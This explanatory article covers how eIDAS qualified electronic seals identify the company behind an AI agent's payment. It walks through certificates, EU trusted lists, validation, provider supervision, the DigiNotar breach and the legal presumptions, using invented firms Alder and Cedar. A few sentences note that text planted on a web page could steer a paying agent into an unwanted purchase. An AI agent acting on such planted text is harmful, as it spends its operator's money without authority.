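# Qualified electronic seals and AI agents' payments: what an eIDAS seal proves about the operator and what it cannot show about the agent

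## Electronic seals, AI agents that pay, and the question of who is responsible

An electronic seal is the digital counterpart of a company stamp. A company attaches it to a document or message so that the recipient can check which company it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The legal basis for such seals is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, short for electronic identification, authentication and trust services. It has applied since July 2016, and a 2024 amendment widened it considerably. It also covers electronic signatures, timestamps, website certificates and a digital identity wallet.

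Companies mostly seal routine paperwork, such as invoices and account statements. A newer use would be sealing payments made by AI agents, which are programs that order and pay for things, often without a person approving the purchase. An agent cannot own money, owe a debt or appear in court, so a seller who deals with one needs to know what company or person is behind it. A seal can help the seller find out, but how much it helps is less clear, because a message can come from a genuine company and still order something the company never allowed.

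### Keys, signatures and certificates

Technically, a seal is a digital signature, which depends on a pair of keys. Each key is a very large number, or a few of them, and software generates the two keys together. The owner signs with the private key, which they keep secret, and gives the public key to anyone who wants to check the signatures. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one.

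To sign a message, the owner's software first runs it through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, the hash. If one comma changes, the hash comes out completely different. The software then combines the hash with the private key, and the result is the signature. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key is a third, *d*. Leaving out some padding that real systems add, the signature *s* on a hash *h* is

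*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The recipient calculates the hash afresh from the message and tests whether *s*^*e* mod *n* gives the same number. With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 5 produces the signature 14, since 5^7 is 78,125, which leaves 14 when divided by 33. The recipient works out 14^3, which is 2,744, and gets a remainder of 5 again. If someone had changed the message so that its hash became 6, the two numbers would disagree. Anyone can break the toy key by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11. In a real key *n* has more than 600 digits.

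A successful check proves that the message has not changed and that the signer had the private key. It does not prove who the signer was, because a public key carries no name and a fraudster can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a bank. A certificate is an electronic document in which a third party confirms that a public key belongs to a named person or company. The third party signs the certificate with its own key. The recipient then has to decide whether to trust the third party. The EU resolves this with official trusted lists of supervised providers.

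The Regulation does not prescribe a technology, so it uses the term "electronic seal creation data" for the private key and "validation data" for the public key.

### Seals, signatures and the three levels

A company's seal and a person's signature use the same mathematics, but they differ legally in who creates them and why. Under Article 3 of the Regulation, only a natural person, meaning a human being, can create an electronic signature, and uses it "to sign". A legal person, meaning a company, association or public body with its own rights and duties, creates a seal to ensure the "origin and integrity" of the data it accompanies. The European Commission's *eIDAS* guide for businesses describes a signature as the expression of a person's agreement to some content and a seal as something close to the traditional business stamp.

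A managing director who signs a supply contract agrees to it, while the company's seal on the same file shows that the file came from the company. Contract law, which Article 2(3) leaves untouched, determines whether the company also bound itself by sealing the file. A qualified signature is legally equivalent to a handwritten one, whereas a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data is intact and that its stated origin is correct.

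A small difference in wording also matters for machines. An advanced signature requires a key that the signatory can use under "sole control", while an advanced seal requires only control. Presumably the drafters had in mind that a company acts through many employees and servers, and that some of those servers seal documents automatically.

Electronic seals come in three levels. The lowest requires only that the data meet the basic definition in Article 3(25). Practitioners call this level "simple", although the Regulation has no adjective for it. If a company signs its messages with a key pair it generated itself, and no third party has confirmed whose key it is, the result is probably only a simple seal. A court may not refuse such a seal as evidence merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the company's opponent can dispute nearly everything about it.

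An advanced seal must meet the four requirements of Article 36. It must be uniquely linked to its creator and able to identify that creator. The creator must be able to use the key with a high level of confidence that the key is under the creator's control. Any later change to the sealed data must be detectable.

A qualified seal is an advanced seal that meets two further requirements. A certified seal creation device, either hardware or a remote service, must hold the private key and create the seal. The seal must also use a qualified certificate, which links the public key to a named legal person and comes from a qualified provider, a firm subject to audits and official supervision. Every member state must recognise a qualified seal whose certificate was issued in another member state. Article 37 also mentions an intermediate form, an advanced seal with a qualified certificate but no certified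 device. The company's name is as well attested as in a qualified seal, but the key is less well protected.

### Agents that pay

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can "plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments", such as buying goods online. Such an agent combines a machine-learning model, today usually a language model, with software that gives the model memory and access to tools. The agent can make payments if one of those tools can move money.

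*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the business version of agent payments, in which a developer fills the agent's wallet with stablecoins, tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value level with a currency such as the dollar. The agent buys what its task requires, perhaps fresh data or help from a more capable model, without anyone approving individual purchases. In the consumer version, the agent fills a shopping cart and checks out on a person's behalf.

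Consumer use has grown very fast. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders across the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, put agents' orders in the days around Black Friday at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. A multiple that large usually means the starting point was tiny. The average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. In Europe, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa has carried out live agent transactions with more than 30 issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all of its European issuers are ready for them.

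Payments between machines are much harder to judge. The best-known figure is for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web resources in stablecoins. Chainalysis data cited by Grigera Naón show that the cumulative number of x402 payments on the Base blockchain rose from roughly 1,500 in mid-2025 to over 138 million by the third quarter of 2026, and that over 87% of them were for less than ten cents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million. They found that 21% went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and that a further 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, screened out suspicious flows on three blockchains and was left with $25.6 million of plausible commerce. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or less than $2 million, looked like the work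 of agents rather than ordinary scripts.

These counts are a poor measure of adoption because, as Ling and colleagues point out, nothing on the blockchain marks who controls a payment. With the full record of every transaction, they could show that 54% of the money had moved in fictitious payments, but they could trace only about $188,000 of the remaining $20.3 million to a service they could name. A seller who receives one payment from an unknown wallet has less information than they had.

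### The operator, and the example of Alder and Cedar

Chan and colleagues state that AI agents are not legal entities, though they note that some scholars want rights for sufficiently capable future ones. For Birch, this means in practice that behind every agent is a real legal entity that pays from its account. But several companies are usually involved in one agent, and it is easy to pick the wrong one as the entity behind it.

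Alder and Cedar are two invented companies. Alder runs an agent that needs data, and Cedar runs an agent that sells it for 40 euros a request. Alder lets its agent spend at most 5,000 euros a month, enough for 125 requests, and at most 100 euros in any one payment. The agent may combine two requests into one payment of 80 euros, but three would cost 120 euros and exceed the limit for a single payment. This is an ordinary arrangement for this kind of agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a close parallel, in which an agent that monitors financial risk buys a price feed from another agent after checking that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is below its spending cap.

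Other firms supply most of what Alder uses. One developed the language model, a second sells the agent software built around it, and a third, the payment provider, holds the wallet or account and moves the money. Alder is the operator: the legal person that deploys the agent and on whose behalf the agent pays. The model's developer may serve millions of other customers with the same model and does not know that Alder wants data from Cedar, so identifying the model that placed an order gives almost no information about who owes the 40 euros. The software vendor is in much the same position. For this reason Chan and colleagues distinguish the underlying model from the agent instance, the particular copy with its own history, tools and user.

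The payment provider is the easiest to mistake for the operator, because its name or address often appears on the transaction. In x402, for example, the sender on the blockchain is a facilitator, a service that relays the payment and covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues therefore had to distinguish between the facilitator, the payer (the wallet that signed), and the operator, who may control many wallets.

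The operator does not automatically bear every loss. Chan and colleagues mention that a manager who reviews an agent's actions might share responsibility with the employee who uses it and the company that employs them both, and a vendor who shipped defective software may also be partly responsible. But a seller's enquiry has to start with the operator. Cedar operates the selling agent and is also the relying party, which receives Alder's seal and acts on it.

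### Four questions in one

Birch divides the question of who is responsible for a payment into three for merchants, who need to know which agent is paying, whom it is acting for, and whether that party actually told it to pay. For a company's seal, a slightly different division works better, into identity, authority, status and conduct. Suppose that Cedar's agent receives an order for 40 euros that carries Alder's qualified seal.

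Seals exist to identify the company that stands behind a message. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate and a registry connect a car to a driver. A qualified certificate authenticates the legal identity well, but the link to the agent depends on how Alder has connected its agent to the sealing key. Birch warns that a signed credential is in effect a statement about nobody if the chain of authority begins with a shell company.

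Authority is the question of whether Alder allowed this payment. An order for 120 euros could bear a genuine seal and still break Alder's limit of 100. Cedar would have to see the limit to notice, for example in a mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable statement of what the agent may do. The monthly limit is harder to check because Cedar knows only its own sales. If Alder's agent has already spent 4,980 euros elsewhere that month, an order for 40 exceeds the limit even though everything Cedar can see looks correct.

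Another question is status, meaning whether what was true when Alder issued its certificate or mandate is still true. Alder may have withdrawn the agent's permission on Monday, after keys were stolen, and the order may arrive on Tuesday. The interval can be far shorter. Grigera Naón reports Chainalysis data in which the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment had fallen from 73 days to 18 minutes.

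Conduct concerns how the agent came to act. Alder's staff may have asked for exactly this data, the model may have misread its task, or text planted on a web page may have steered it towards the purchase. In each case, Cedar would receive the same order with a seal that passes the same check. Payment records have a similar limit. Hodge notes that a scheduled script and an agent leave identical traces on the blockchain, and that x402 has no step at which a human approves the payment.

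## How a seal is traced to a company through its certificate and the EU trusted lists

Cedar can find out which company sealed an order without having dealt with that company before. Its software checks the seal certificate, which normally arrives with the order, against the public lists in which European governments name their qualified providers. The answer is only as reliable as the checks the provider made before issuing the certificate.

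### What the provider checks before it issues a certificate

Suppose Alder is a Belgian company that buys its certificate from Hazel, an invented qualified provider in Austria. It may do so because the eIDAS Regulation bars member states from restricting trust services from other member states.

Article 24 requires Hazel to verify Alder's identity and allows several methods. An authorised representative of Alder can appear in person with the evidence that national law requires. Alder can use a European Digital Identity Wallet, or another electronic identity that a member state has notified at the highest level of assurance. Hazel can also accept an existing qualified signature or seal, provided that the issuer of its certificate verified the holder's identity by one of the other methods. Otherwise, a long series of certificates, each obtained with the previous one, could all depend on one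 weak identity check. Finally, Hazel can use a different procedure, such as a video interview, if an accredited auditor has confirmed that it identifies people with a high level of confidence.

To check a company such as Alder, Hazel must establish that it exists, normally from an official register, and that the person applying has authority to act for it. The certificate will contain Alder's name but need not contain the applicant's. If Alder later denies having ordered the certificate, the evidence is in Hazel's files. Hazel must keep these accessible for as long as necessary, even after Hazel itself has stopped trading.

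Some providers and countries have been stricter about this than others. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) is meant to even out the differences by making ETSI TS 119 461 the common technical standard for identity checks. ETSI is the European telecommunications standards body, and it wrote most of the technical rules for seals. Where software alone checks an applicant, the provider must set targets for how often the system accepts an impostor or rejects a genuine applicant. Those targets must be at least as strict as any it has set for checks that combine software with human review. A laboratory or national authority must also test the provider's methods for validating physical identity documents, and repeat the test every two years.

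These rules apply only from 19 August 2027. Providers that already had qualified status before 20 May 2024 had to prove by 21 May 2026 that they met the revised Article 24, so they must comply with it for more than a year before the common standard applies. A certificate that Alder buys in this period may rest on somewhat different checks from one it buys in 2028, although both have the same legal status.

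Hazel does not investigate whether Alder can pay its debts, whether it has cheated other suppliers, or what software it runs, and Article 24 does not require it to. Hazel need not know that Alder has an AI agent. A company founded last week with an empty bank account can get the same kind of certificate as a large bank if its papers are in order. Birch's warning about shell companies therefore applies to qualified certificates too.

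### What the certificate contains

Annex III of the European Union's Regulation lists the contents of a seal certificate. The right-hand column shows how Alder's might look.

| What Annex III requires | Alder's certificate |
|---|---|
| A machine-readable indication that this is a qualified certificate for electronic seal | Two standard codes, one for "qualified" and one for "seal" |
| The provider's name, member state and registration number | Hazel, Austria, and Hazel's register number |
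| The name of the company that creates the seal and, where one exists, its registration number | Alder, NTRBE-0123456789 |
| The public key | The counterpart of the private key in Alder's seal creation device |
| The start and end of the period of validity | 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2028 |
| An identity code unique to the provider | A serial number |
| The provider's own advanced signature or seal | Hazel's signature over the whole certificate |
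| A place to obtain, free of charge, the certificate that supports the provider's signature | A web address at Hazel |
| The validity status of the certificate, or a place to enquire about it | The address of Hazel's status service |
| An indication, where it applies, that the private key is in a qualified device | A further standard code |

The registration number matters because different companies can have the same name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, like the well-known payments firm, and obtained a genuine website certificate for it. The issuer made no mistake, since Carroll's company did have that name.

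*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1943* (2025) requires seal certificates to include an "organizationIdentifier" field as well as the company's name. If the company has an appropriate registration number, the field must contain it exactly as it appears in the official record. ETSI's *STN EN 319 412-1 V1.6.1* (2025) defines the format as three letters for the type of number, two letters for the country, a hyphen, and the number itself. NTR stands for a national trade register, VAT for a tax number, PSD for a payment firm's authorisation number, and LEI for the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that companies use mainly in financial markets. An LEI is not tied to one country, so it takes the placeholder country code XG.

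NTRBE-0123456789 therefore means number 0123456789 in the Belgian register. Cedar could look up that number to find Alder's directors, registered address and perhaps accounts, none of which are in the certificate. But if Cedar's list of approved customers contains VAT numbers and the certificate has a trade-register number, a simple comparison of the two strings will fail even for a genuine customer. In Belgium the two identifiers differ only in their prefix, but in Germany, for instance, the numbers themselves are different.

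Under Article 38, nobody may require a certificate to contain anything further, so no member state can make Hazel include the name of Alder's agent or the agent's spending limit. A provider may add voluntary attributes, as long as they do not interfere with recognition of the seal in other countries. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025) defines one such attribute, a code for the Article 24 method that the provider used to identify the holder. With this code, Cedar could in principle treat a certificate issued after an in-person meeting differently from one issued after an automated check.

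The European Commission's 2025 regulation cites the September 2023 edition of ETSI's profile for company certificates, with some amendments. ETSI issued a new edition in July 2026, *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI); Certificate Profiles; Part 3* (2026), so Cedar's software may have to handle certificates built to either.

### From the Commission's list to the provider's entry

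Anyone can produce a file that looks like a certificate from Hazel for Alder. To detect a forgery, Cedar needs Hazel's real public key. It also needs to know that Hazel had qualified status. A national trusted list provides both. Article 22 requires every member state to publish such a list, signed or sealed, in a form suitable for automated processing. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which also apply the Regulation, publish lists too. Together the lists have named more than 200 active qualified providers in recent years, not all of which issue seal certificates.

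Cedar must consult the list of the country where the provider has its seat. For Alder's certificate that is the Austrian list, even though Alder is Belgian.

The Commission's List of Trusted Lists (LOTL) helps Cedar find the right national list and check that it is genuine. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2164* (2025) describes the LOTL as a "list of links (pointers)" to the national lists. For Austria, it gives the address of the Austrian list and the certificates with which the Austrian authority signs that list. It has no entry for Hazel. The national lists contain the providers' service certificates, so software that downloads only the LOTL cannot validate a company seal.

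Cedar cannot use the LOTL to check the LOTL's own authenticity. The Commission therefore publishes the certificates for checking it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's gazette, and developers build them into their software. Cedar's software can then use the LOTL to authenticate the Austrian list. It accepts Hazel's key because the key appears in that list. Neither the Commission nor Austria issues Hazel a certificate for this purpose. A key that software accepts without a further certificate is called a trust anchor.

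Each service Hazel offers has its own entry. An entry for issuing qualified certificates has the type "CA/QC", where CA stands for certification authority. An additional code shows whether the service covers signatures, seals or websites. The entry also contains the service's name, public key and current status, and the date that status took effect. Since July 2016 the status for a qualified service has been "granted". If Hazel had qualified status only for timestamps, a seal certificate from Hazel would not be qualified, even if Hazel had checked its customer carefully.

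By default, Alder's certificate must also contain the code that marks it as qualified, and any code for its type must name exactly one type. The national list can contain corrections, known as qualifiers, for certificates whose contents are incomplete or unusual. One qualifier, "NotQualified", overrides the code in the certificate. Another shows that a qualified provider manages the key on the company's behalf, as happens when Alder uses a remote sealing service. Cedar's software therefore has to read the certificate and the list together.

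The lists also contain past statuses, so Cedar can check a seal from last year against Hazel's status at that time.

Until 2026, the EU trusted lists followed version 2.1.1 of ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI); Trusted Lists* (2015). The European Commission's decision of October 2025 replaced it with version 2.4.1 from 29 April 2026, mainly because the old format could not properly show the new qualified services created by the 2024 amendment to the Regulation, such as archiving and the management of remote seal devices.

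The other reason was security. The decision mentions "certain known and reported vulnerabilities" in how software signs the lists, without describing them, and requires the signature to refer to the entire document. The concern is presumably signature wrapping, in which an attacker moves the signed part of a file without changing it and puts false data where the software will look. The software then verifies one part of the file and reads another. An attacker who could do this to the Austrian list could add a provider of their own.

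The Commission delayed the change by six months to give relying parties time to adapt. Its validation rules, published a month before the decision, refer to version 2.3.1 of the same standard, so developers had to resolve the mismatch.

### Validating one order from Alder

On Tuesday at ten, Cedar's agent receives an order for 40 euros with Alder's seal and certificate attached. Article 32 of the European Union's Regulation sets the conditions for confirming that a qualified signature is valid, and Article 40 applies them to seals. ETSI's *SIST EN 319 102-1* (2024) turns the technical part into a procedure that software can follow, and leaves the question of legal validity aside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1945* (2025) links the two, and a validation that follows the standards it names enjoys a presumption that it meets the legal conditions. In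 simplified form, the steps are these:

1. Cedar's software downloads the LOTL and checks its signature against the certificates from the *Official Journal*. It finds the entry for Austria, downloads the Austrian list from the address given there, and checks that list's signature too.
2. It looks for Hazel's certificate service in the Austrian list and confirms that the service covers seals and had the status "granted" at the relevant time. For a new order that is Tuesday at ten. For an old one, it is the earliest time at which Cedar can prove that the seal existed, for example with a qualified timestamp.
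3. It builds the certificate path. Here the path is short, because Hazel's listed key directly signed Alder's certificate. If Hazel used an intermediate certificate, the software would verify that one as well. It also checks that Alder's certificate has not expired and contains the codes for a qualified seal certificate.
4. It asks whether Hazel has revoked the certificate, using either a published list of revoked certificates or an online query. The information about Alder's certificate may be at most 24 hours old.
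5. It calculates the hash of the order and tests the seal with Alder's public key, as in the earlier example with *n* and *e*.
6. It confirms from the certificate, and from any qualifier in the Austrian list, that the private key is in a qualified seal creation device.

Developers can reorder some of these steps. Cedar also need not repeat them all for each sale of 40 euros. It can store the lists and Hazel's entry, refresh them regularly, and check only the seal and its certificate's revocation status at each sale. Article 24(4) requires Hazel to provide status information to any relying party automatically and free of charge, so the check is affordable even for very small payments.

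The device check is weaker than the rest. Cedar cannot inspect Alder's device, and Annex III requires only an indication that the key is in one, so Cedar depends on what Hazel has put in the certificate. Cedar also relies on the certificate for Alder's control over the key, which Article 36 requires, because software can verify a signature exactly but cannot directly observe who controls a machine in Alder's office.

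The ETSI procedure has three possible results. "Total-passed" means the cryptographic checks succeeded and the certificate met the conditions set for the validation. "Total-failed" means something is definitely wrong, for example that someone has changed the price in Alder's order. "Indeterminate" means the software lacks the information to decide. This can happen when Hazel's status service is offline, and Cedar can then try again a few minutes later.

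A revoked certificate can also produce an indeterminate result. Suppose that Hazel revoked Alder's certificate at nine and that the order arrived at ten with no reliable date. Alder may have sealed it at half past eight, when the certificate was still valid. A timestamp on the seal from before nine would prove that the seal was made before the revocation. A timestamp from half past nine would leave the question open, because it proves only that the seal existed by then. To prove that the seal was made after nine, the sealed data must include something that did not exist before nine, such as a timestamp issued after nine and then sealed with the order.

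The European Commission's rules use "indeterminate" in another sense too, which can confuse readers of validation reports. After the technical procedure, the software checks whether the seal counts as an EU qualified seal. If a required check fails at this stage, the process stops and the report must classify the seal as indeterminate, meaning neither a qualified signature nor a qualified seal. The order may still be intact and may have come from Alder. Cedar should therefore read the whole report, not just the last line, particularly if an agent uses that line to decide whether to deliver.

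Cedar can also pay a qualified provider to validate seals under Articles 33 and 40. The provider returns the results automatically, with its own advanced signature or seal on them. For a small seller, this is probably safer than writing the software itself, and it leaves a record of what Cedar checked and when. But the provider learns who is buying from Cedar unless the service works from hashes alone.

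### How authorities supervise the providers

All of this depends on Hazel's honesty and competence, and the Regulation requires outside checks on both. Accredited auditors, called conformity assessment bodies, examine the provider. A national supervisory body reads their reports and decides on the provider's status.

Before Hazel could sell its first qualified certificate, it had to send the Austrian supervisor an auditor's report showing that it met the requirements. A supervisor has three months to decide or explain why it needs longer, and the European Commission's Regulation 2025/1572 requires it to establish a methodology for this verification. A provider may start selling qualified certificates only once its qualified status appears in the national list, so Cedar should always be able to find the provider of a qualified certificate there.

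After that, Hazel must pay for an audit at least every 24 months and send the report to the supervisor within three working days. The supervisor may attend as an observer, and may order another audit at any time at Hazel's expense. Hazel must have money or insurance to meet claims for damages. If it plans to stop issuing certificates, it must give three months' notice and have a plan for keeping its records available. Because two years is a long time in computer security, the European Commission's certificate regulation also provides for a scan for known vulnerabilities every quarter and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, every year.

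If Hazel fails to meet a requirement, the supervisor normally sets a deadline to fix the problem. If Hazel misses the deadline and the failure is serious enough, the supervisor must withdraw the qualified status of the whole company or of the affected service. The authority responsible for the Austrian list then updates the entry, and validation software across Europe can pick up the change at its next download. Hazel can also be fined, and national law must set the maximum fine for a company at no less than 5 million euros or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A customer or relying party that suffers a loss may also have a claim against Hazel.

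Many of the detailed rules are too new to have a track record. The CRC, Bulgaria's communications regulator, lists 25 of the Commission's implementing acts under the Regulation, 20 of them from 2025. One, from October 2025, covers how countries accredit the auditors and what an audit report must contain. It will take at least one full audit cycle to see whether auditors in different countries have become equally strict.

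### When an issuer fails: DigiNotar

The best-known failure of a European certificate issuer happened in 2011, before the Regulation existed. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites and government systems, as well as qualified certificates for signatures. An intruder entered its network in June and, on 10 July, made its servers issue a certificate for Google's websites that Google had never requested. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the breach and counted 531 false certificates. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

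DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and did not tell the public. The breach became public at the end of August after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, the Dutch government took control of its operations, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt.

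The false certificates had genuine DigiNotar signatures, so software that checked only the signatures would have accepted them. The intruder could create them without stealing the company's private keys, which were in protected hardware, by controlling the servers that were allowed to use the keys. DigiNotar had passed its audits, yet Fox-IT found that the company's certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them. The servers Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software.

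Some current rules address these faults fairly directly. Article 24 of the eIDAS Regulation requires a provider to report a breach with a significant impact within 24 hours, both to its supervisor and to the people affected if it can identify them. DigiNotar did not disclose its breach for more than five weeks. The quarterly and annual tests should find a weak password sooner than an audit every two years would.

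But a similar attack on Hazel could still succeed until someone discovered the breach. The intruder could generate a key pair, have Hazel's servers certify the public key as Alder's, and send Cedar an order under Alder's name. The Austrian list would still show Hazel's service as "granted", and every step of the validation could pass. A stricter check by Cedar would not help, because Cedar relies on Hazel to identify the key's owner.

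Alder might have no way of noticing either. After DigiNotar, Google's engineers developed public logs of website certificates, where site owners can look for certificates they never ordered. The Regulation requires no such log for seal certificates. Under Article 24, the public can retrieve the data a provider stores only if the person concerned consents. Alder would probably learn of the false certificate only when a seller complained about an order Alder never placed.

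## What EU law presumes from a qualified seal

Suppose Cedar delivers the data, Alder does not pay, and the dispute goes to court. Few companies would sue over 40 euros, but the same rules would apply to a year of unpaid orders. Cedar submits the sealed order and a report validating the seal as qualified. Alder denies that the order came from it. Article 35 of the eIDAS Regulation determines which of them has to prove its case.

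### The two rules in Article 35

Under Article 35(1), a court may not reject a seal "solely" because it is electronic or not qualified. The court may still refuse the seal on grounds that would also exclude a paper document, such as irrelevance, or admit it and find that it proves very little.

Under Article 35(2), a court must presume that data with a qualified seal is intact and that its origin is correct, unless someone proves otherwise. Ordinarily, Cedar would have to prove that the order came from Alder and that nobody had changed it. With a qualified seal, Cedar has to prove only that the seal is qualified. Alder must then prove that the order came from someone else or that someone altered it. If the judge cannot tell who is right, Alder loses on this point, whereas with a lesser seal Cedar would lose.

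An article in the National Law Review describes the same shift for signatures in Belgium, where anyone relying on a signature below the qualified level must prove who made it and that the content is intact. The *Guide de sélection du niveau des signatures et des cachets électroniques* from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency that supervises French providers, explains that a qualified signature in France counts as reliable until someone proves the contrary. Article 35 does not specify how convincing the contrary proof must be. Recital 22 of the Regulation leaves legal effects to national law where the Regulation has no rule of its own, so judges in different countries may expect different amounts of evidence from Alder.

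The presumption does not cover whether the figures in a sealed invoice are correct or fair, according to *Security guidelines on the appropriate use of qualified electronic seals* (2016) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA also treats any date in the seal as the company's own declaration. To prove the time, Cedar needs a qualified timestamp, which has a separate presumption of accuracy under Article 41.

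Article 35 does not cover delivery either. Someone who intercepts Alder's order can send Cedar a second copy, which passes the same validation, so each order needs a unique number that Cedar accepts only once. Article 43 does create a presumption about who sent the data, who received it and when, if the data went through a qualified registered delivery service, the electronic counterpart of registered mail.

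"Origin" is also a vague word, but it probably means that Alder issued the data in this form, whoever composed it. ENISA suggests that companies seal proofs of payment to preserve them, and a proof of payment may well come from a bank. Alder's seal on a bank's receipt cannot mean that Alder wrote the receipt. On this reading, the presumption also covers an order whose text came from another company's language model.

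### How Alder could rebut the presumption

Alder could dispute that the seal was qualified. The certification of a seal creation device lasts at most five years and requires a vulnerability assessment every two years. If Alder showed that its device had lost its certification before it created the seal, Article 35(2) would not apply and Cedar would have to prove the order's origin. The seal would still be good evidence, and a judge might have little sympathy for a company that based its defence on its own neglect of the device.

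Alternatively, Alder could accept that the seal was qualified and prove that the order came from someone else, such as a thief who used its key. Proving a theft would not be enough, because Alder could have sealed the order before the theft. Suppose a thief got into Alder's sealing system at eleven on Monday night. Alder would need evidence connecting the thief to this order, such as an access log showing that an unknown user sealed data with the same hash as the order at ten past eleven. If the sealed order had a qualified timestamp from Monday noon, the theft could not explain it unless Alder also disproved the timestamp.

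Alder might never have had the key, if an impostor obtained the certificate or an intruder created it, as happened at DigiNotar. Alder would then need Hazel's files to show that nobody with authority had applied for the certificate.

Proving that no employee saw the order would not help Alder. ENISA describes a hospital that seals hundreds of documents a day on a server where the key stays active for several hours. Those seals are valid even though the director does not enter a PIN for each one, provided access to the server is secure.

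ENISA also lists arguments that a company might make in a dispute. The company may deny having sealed anything or say that it sealed a different message, both of which contradict the presumed facts. It may also argue that someone deceived it into sealing, which is compatible with those facts. If text on a web page tricked Alder's agent into ordering, the order still came from Alder and nobody changed it afterwards. The same is true of an order that exceeds Alder's spending limit. In either case, Alder would have to look for a defence in contract law.

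### Why a qualified signature has a stronger effect

Article 25(2) gives a qualified signature "the equivalent legal effect of a handwritten signature". Article 35 has no such rule for seals. This matters because a handwritten signature usually does more than identify the signer. Chambre des Métiers' *La signature électronique* (2023) quotes Luxembourg's Civil Code, under which a signature also shows that the signer adheres to the content. In Belgium, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digitalisation of legal workflow*, a qualified signature creates a presumption of both identity and adherence. The EU presumption for seals roughly covers identity but does not cover adherence.

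Some descriptions of seals blur this difference. The Greek provider HARICA describes a seal as capturing the signatory's "intent to be bound" by the document, which goes further than Article 35. ENISA's guide states that qualified seals have the same legal effect as a "handwritten seal", a term that does not appear in the Regulation and has no obvious legal meaning.

Article 2(3) confirms that the gap is deliberate. The Regulation does not affect national or EU law on the conclusion and validity of contracts or the form of legal acts. The 2024 amendment added sector-specific requirements of form to this list. If national law requires a handwritten signature on a guarantee, for example, Alder cannot rely on Article 35 to seal it instead.

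This may matter little for a 40-euro purchase of data. Most European legal systems let companies make such a contract in any form, even by telephone, so the seal only has to serve as evidence. But the court must still decide whether Alder agreed to buy, and if no person saw the order, that depends on how contract law treats automated conduct.

### How countries differ on seals and consent

Belgium has gone furthest towards treating a seal as a signature. Under its law of 21 July 2016, a qualified seal on a legal act counts as the handwritten signature of the person who represents the company. Gobert, who helped to draft the law, argues in *La loi belge du 21 juillet 2016 mettant en œuvre le règlement* (2016) that the Regulation does not itself give seals binding force but leaves member states free to do so. Belgium notified the Commission of the rule before adopting it, and the Commission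 raised no objection.

Alder is a Belgian company, but the rule applies only if all parties to the act live or are established in Belgium. If Cedar is also Belgian, the court can treat the sealed order as though Alder's representative had signed it by hand, but the rule does not apply if Cedar is Estonian. Hazel's location in Austria makes no difference because the condition covers the parties, not the certificate's issuer. The rule also does not change company law on representation. Gobert adds that the rule applies only when the company uses the seal to express consent, and Alder could still dispute that it did so if its software seals everything that leaves its servers.

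In *The Electronic Seal as a Solution to Prove the Intent*, Kask (2021) found the legal meaning of seals much less clear in Estonia, even though companies there used them widely and the country had legislated on them as early as 2009. A seal did not satisfy Estonian legal requirements for a handwritten signature or its electronic equivalent, and a transaction in the wrong form was generally void. Kask proposed an amendment to close this gap. She also found the legal meaning of seals unclear in most other EU countries and warned that differing national rules were undermining their recognition across borders.

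French law distinguishes seals from signatures in principle, and ANSSI associates consent only with the signature. Specific French rules can still let a seal replace a signature. *Article D589-5*, reproduced by French Business Law, allows this in criminal procedure for an advanced seal with a qualified certificate.

All member states must recognise Alder's seal as a qualified seal, and the presumption in Article 35 applies in all of them. They do not have to recognise the additional effect that Belgian law gives it. Cedar therefore cannot assume that a seal that counts as a signature in one country will count as one in another. It may prefer to define what a sealed order means in a framework contract signed by people.

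### What the recitals add, and whether Alder can seal its agent

Recital 59 of the original 2014 eIDAS regulation describes seals as evidence that a company issued a document, "ensuring certainty of the document's origin and integrity". "Certainty" is stronger than the presumption in Article 35, which a party can rebut. The article takes precedence because recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it but do not create rules.

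Under Recital 58, when a transaction requires a qualified seal from a company, a qualified signature from the company's authorised representative should be equally acceptable. The recital does not provide for the reverse, so it does not support a company that wants to use its seal where the law requires a signature. Gobert instead concludes from it that EU law does not always require a human signature for a company's consent. Both readings are possible, because national law may require a signature where EU law does not.

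Recital 65 is the most interesting one for AI agents because it states that a seal can authenticate "any digital asset of the legal person, such as software code or servers". Alder's agent consists largely of software, so Alder could seal the program files, the standing instructions and the list of tools. Anyone who received these files could check that they came from Alder and that nobody had changed them. This could help in a later dispute about which version Alder had approved.

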